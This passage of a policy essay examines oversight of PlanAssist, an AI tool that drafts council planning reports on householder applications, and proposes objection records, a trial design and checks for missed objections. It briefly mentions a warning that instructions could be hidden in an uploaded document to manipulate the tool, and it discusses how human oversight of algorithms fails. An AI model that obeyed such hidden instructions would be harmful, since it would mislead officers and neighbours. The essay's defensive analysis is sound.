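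The delegation rules and PlanAssist are separate reforms, each with a reasonable case, but together they mean that in a council using the tool, one officer's reading of a machine-written draft may be the last check on the merits of a householder application. The change affects a small share of planning decisions, because officers already made well over nine in ten of them. Committees were also an imperfect safeguard, since the people who speak at public meetings are unrepresentative. But a call-in gave a resident with an unusual objection a second group of readers, who could also hear it from the resident directly.

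### Appeals, records and unusual cases

The appeal system won't catch a missed objection, because neighbours can't appeal when a council approves an extension. An applicant who is refused permission can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, which considers the merits afresh. Neighbours can only ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful, usually within six weeks and at considerable cost.

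A council that judges PlanAssist by its appeals will therefore hear about wrongful refusals but almost never about neighbours whose objections were missed. If the tool nudged officers towards approving more, appeals would fall, and this would look like an improvement. An alternative that would take little work is to let any objector ask a second officer to check whether the report dealt with the objection, without reopening the whole decision.

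That check is much easier if the report lists each concern and what the officer did about it. Part of the record for the invented extension might look like this.

| Concern | Source | Material? | What the officer checked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom loses its only daylight | Letter 3, page 2 | Yes | Site visit and drawings | Applicant sets the upper floor back |
| New window overlooks the garden | Letter 2 | Yes | Latest drawings | Revised plan no longer has this window |
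| House next door will lose value | Letter 1 | No | Nothing further | Officer explains why it can't count |

The second row guards against a mistake that Urbanist Architecture describes, in which an assessment relies on a drawing the applicant has since revised. Regulations from 2014 already require officers to keep a written record, with reasons, when they grant permission on a council's behalf. Larter and Thacker say that the prototype records its work at every step. Those records could show afterwards whether the sentence about the bedroom reached the summary, but nobody will look unless they suspect a problem.

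The neighbour is the person most likely to suspect an omission. If PlanAssist let people correct the summaries of their letters, as MHCLG says Greater Cambridge does for its local plan, she would see at once that the summary of her letter left out her husband's window.

Reasons tied to evidence also help, but only if the officer has done the reasoning, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for either outcome. The officer could note a provisional view on the main dispute before opening the tool's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs of this kind with 199 people on a nutrition task. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first than when it only explained the advice. They also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a council that chose software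 by officers' satisfaction might reject the designs that work best.

Some cases should go to a person from the start. The tool's own confidence is a poor way to pick them, because it can't flag what it has overlooked. A simpler rule would be for an officer to read the original letters before the draft whenever anyone has objected. This is impractical for large consultations, but a house extension usually attracts a handful of letters at most. Even if officers spent 15 minutes on letters for every one of England's roughly 245,000 householder applications a year, it would take about 61,000 hours, the work of some 40 full-time officers. Reading the letters first would also protect against manipulation. Urbanist Architecture warns that someone could hide instructions to the tool in an uploaded document, and an officer who had already read an objection would notice if the draft ignored it.

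### Testing officers with and without the tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed tool look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool. The PlanAssist trial is a good opportunity to do this.

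Because the councils are joining in three groups, researchers could compare those already using the tool with those still waiting. Comparing each council before and after it joins would be much less reliable, because the delegation rules changed at almost the same time. The best design would randomly assign applications within each council to officers with or without PlanAssist.

Suppose officers approve 88 per cent of applications without the tool and 90 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 3,800 applications in each group. Fifteen average councils receive around 11,000 householder applications a year, so the trial is large enough.

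Approval rates alone can't show whether reports missed objections. To check, an experienced planner who doesn't know which reports used the tool could read the complete files for a random sample of contested cases, list every material concern, and see which ones each report addressed. If reports omit a concern in 1 per cent of cases, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including no such case, compared with 5 per cent for a sample of 300.

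The councils should publish the number of omissions separately, because an average accuracy score can hide them, as it can for consultation summaries. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues that a model for predicting car accidents looked almost perfectly accurate to senior managers, though only a fifth of its warnings were right. It looked accurate because so few of its 40 million records involved a crash.
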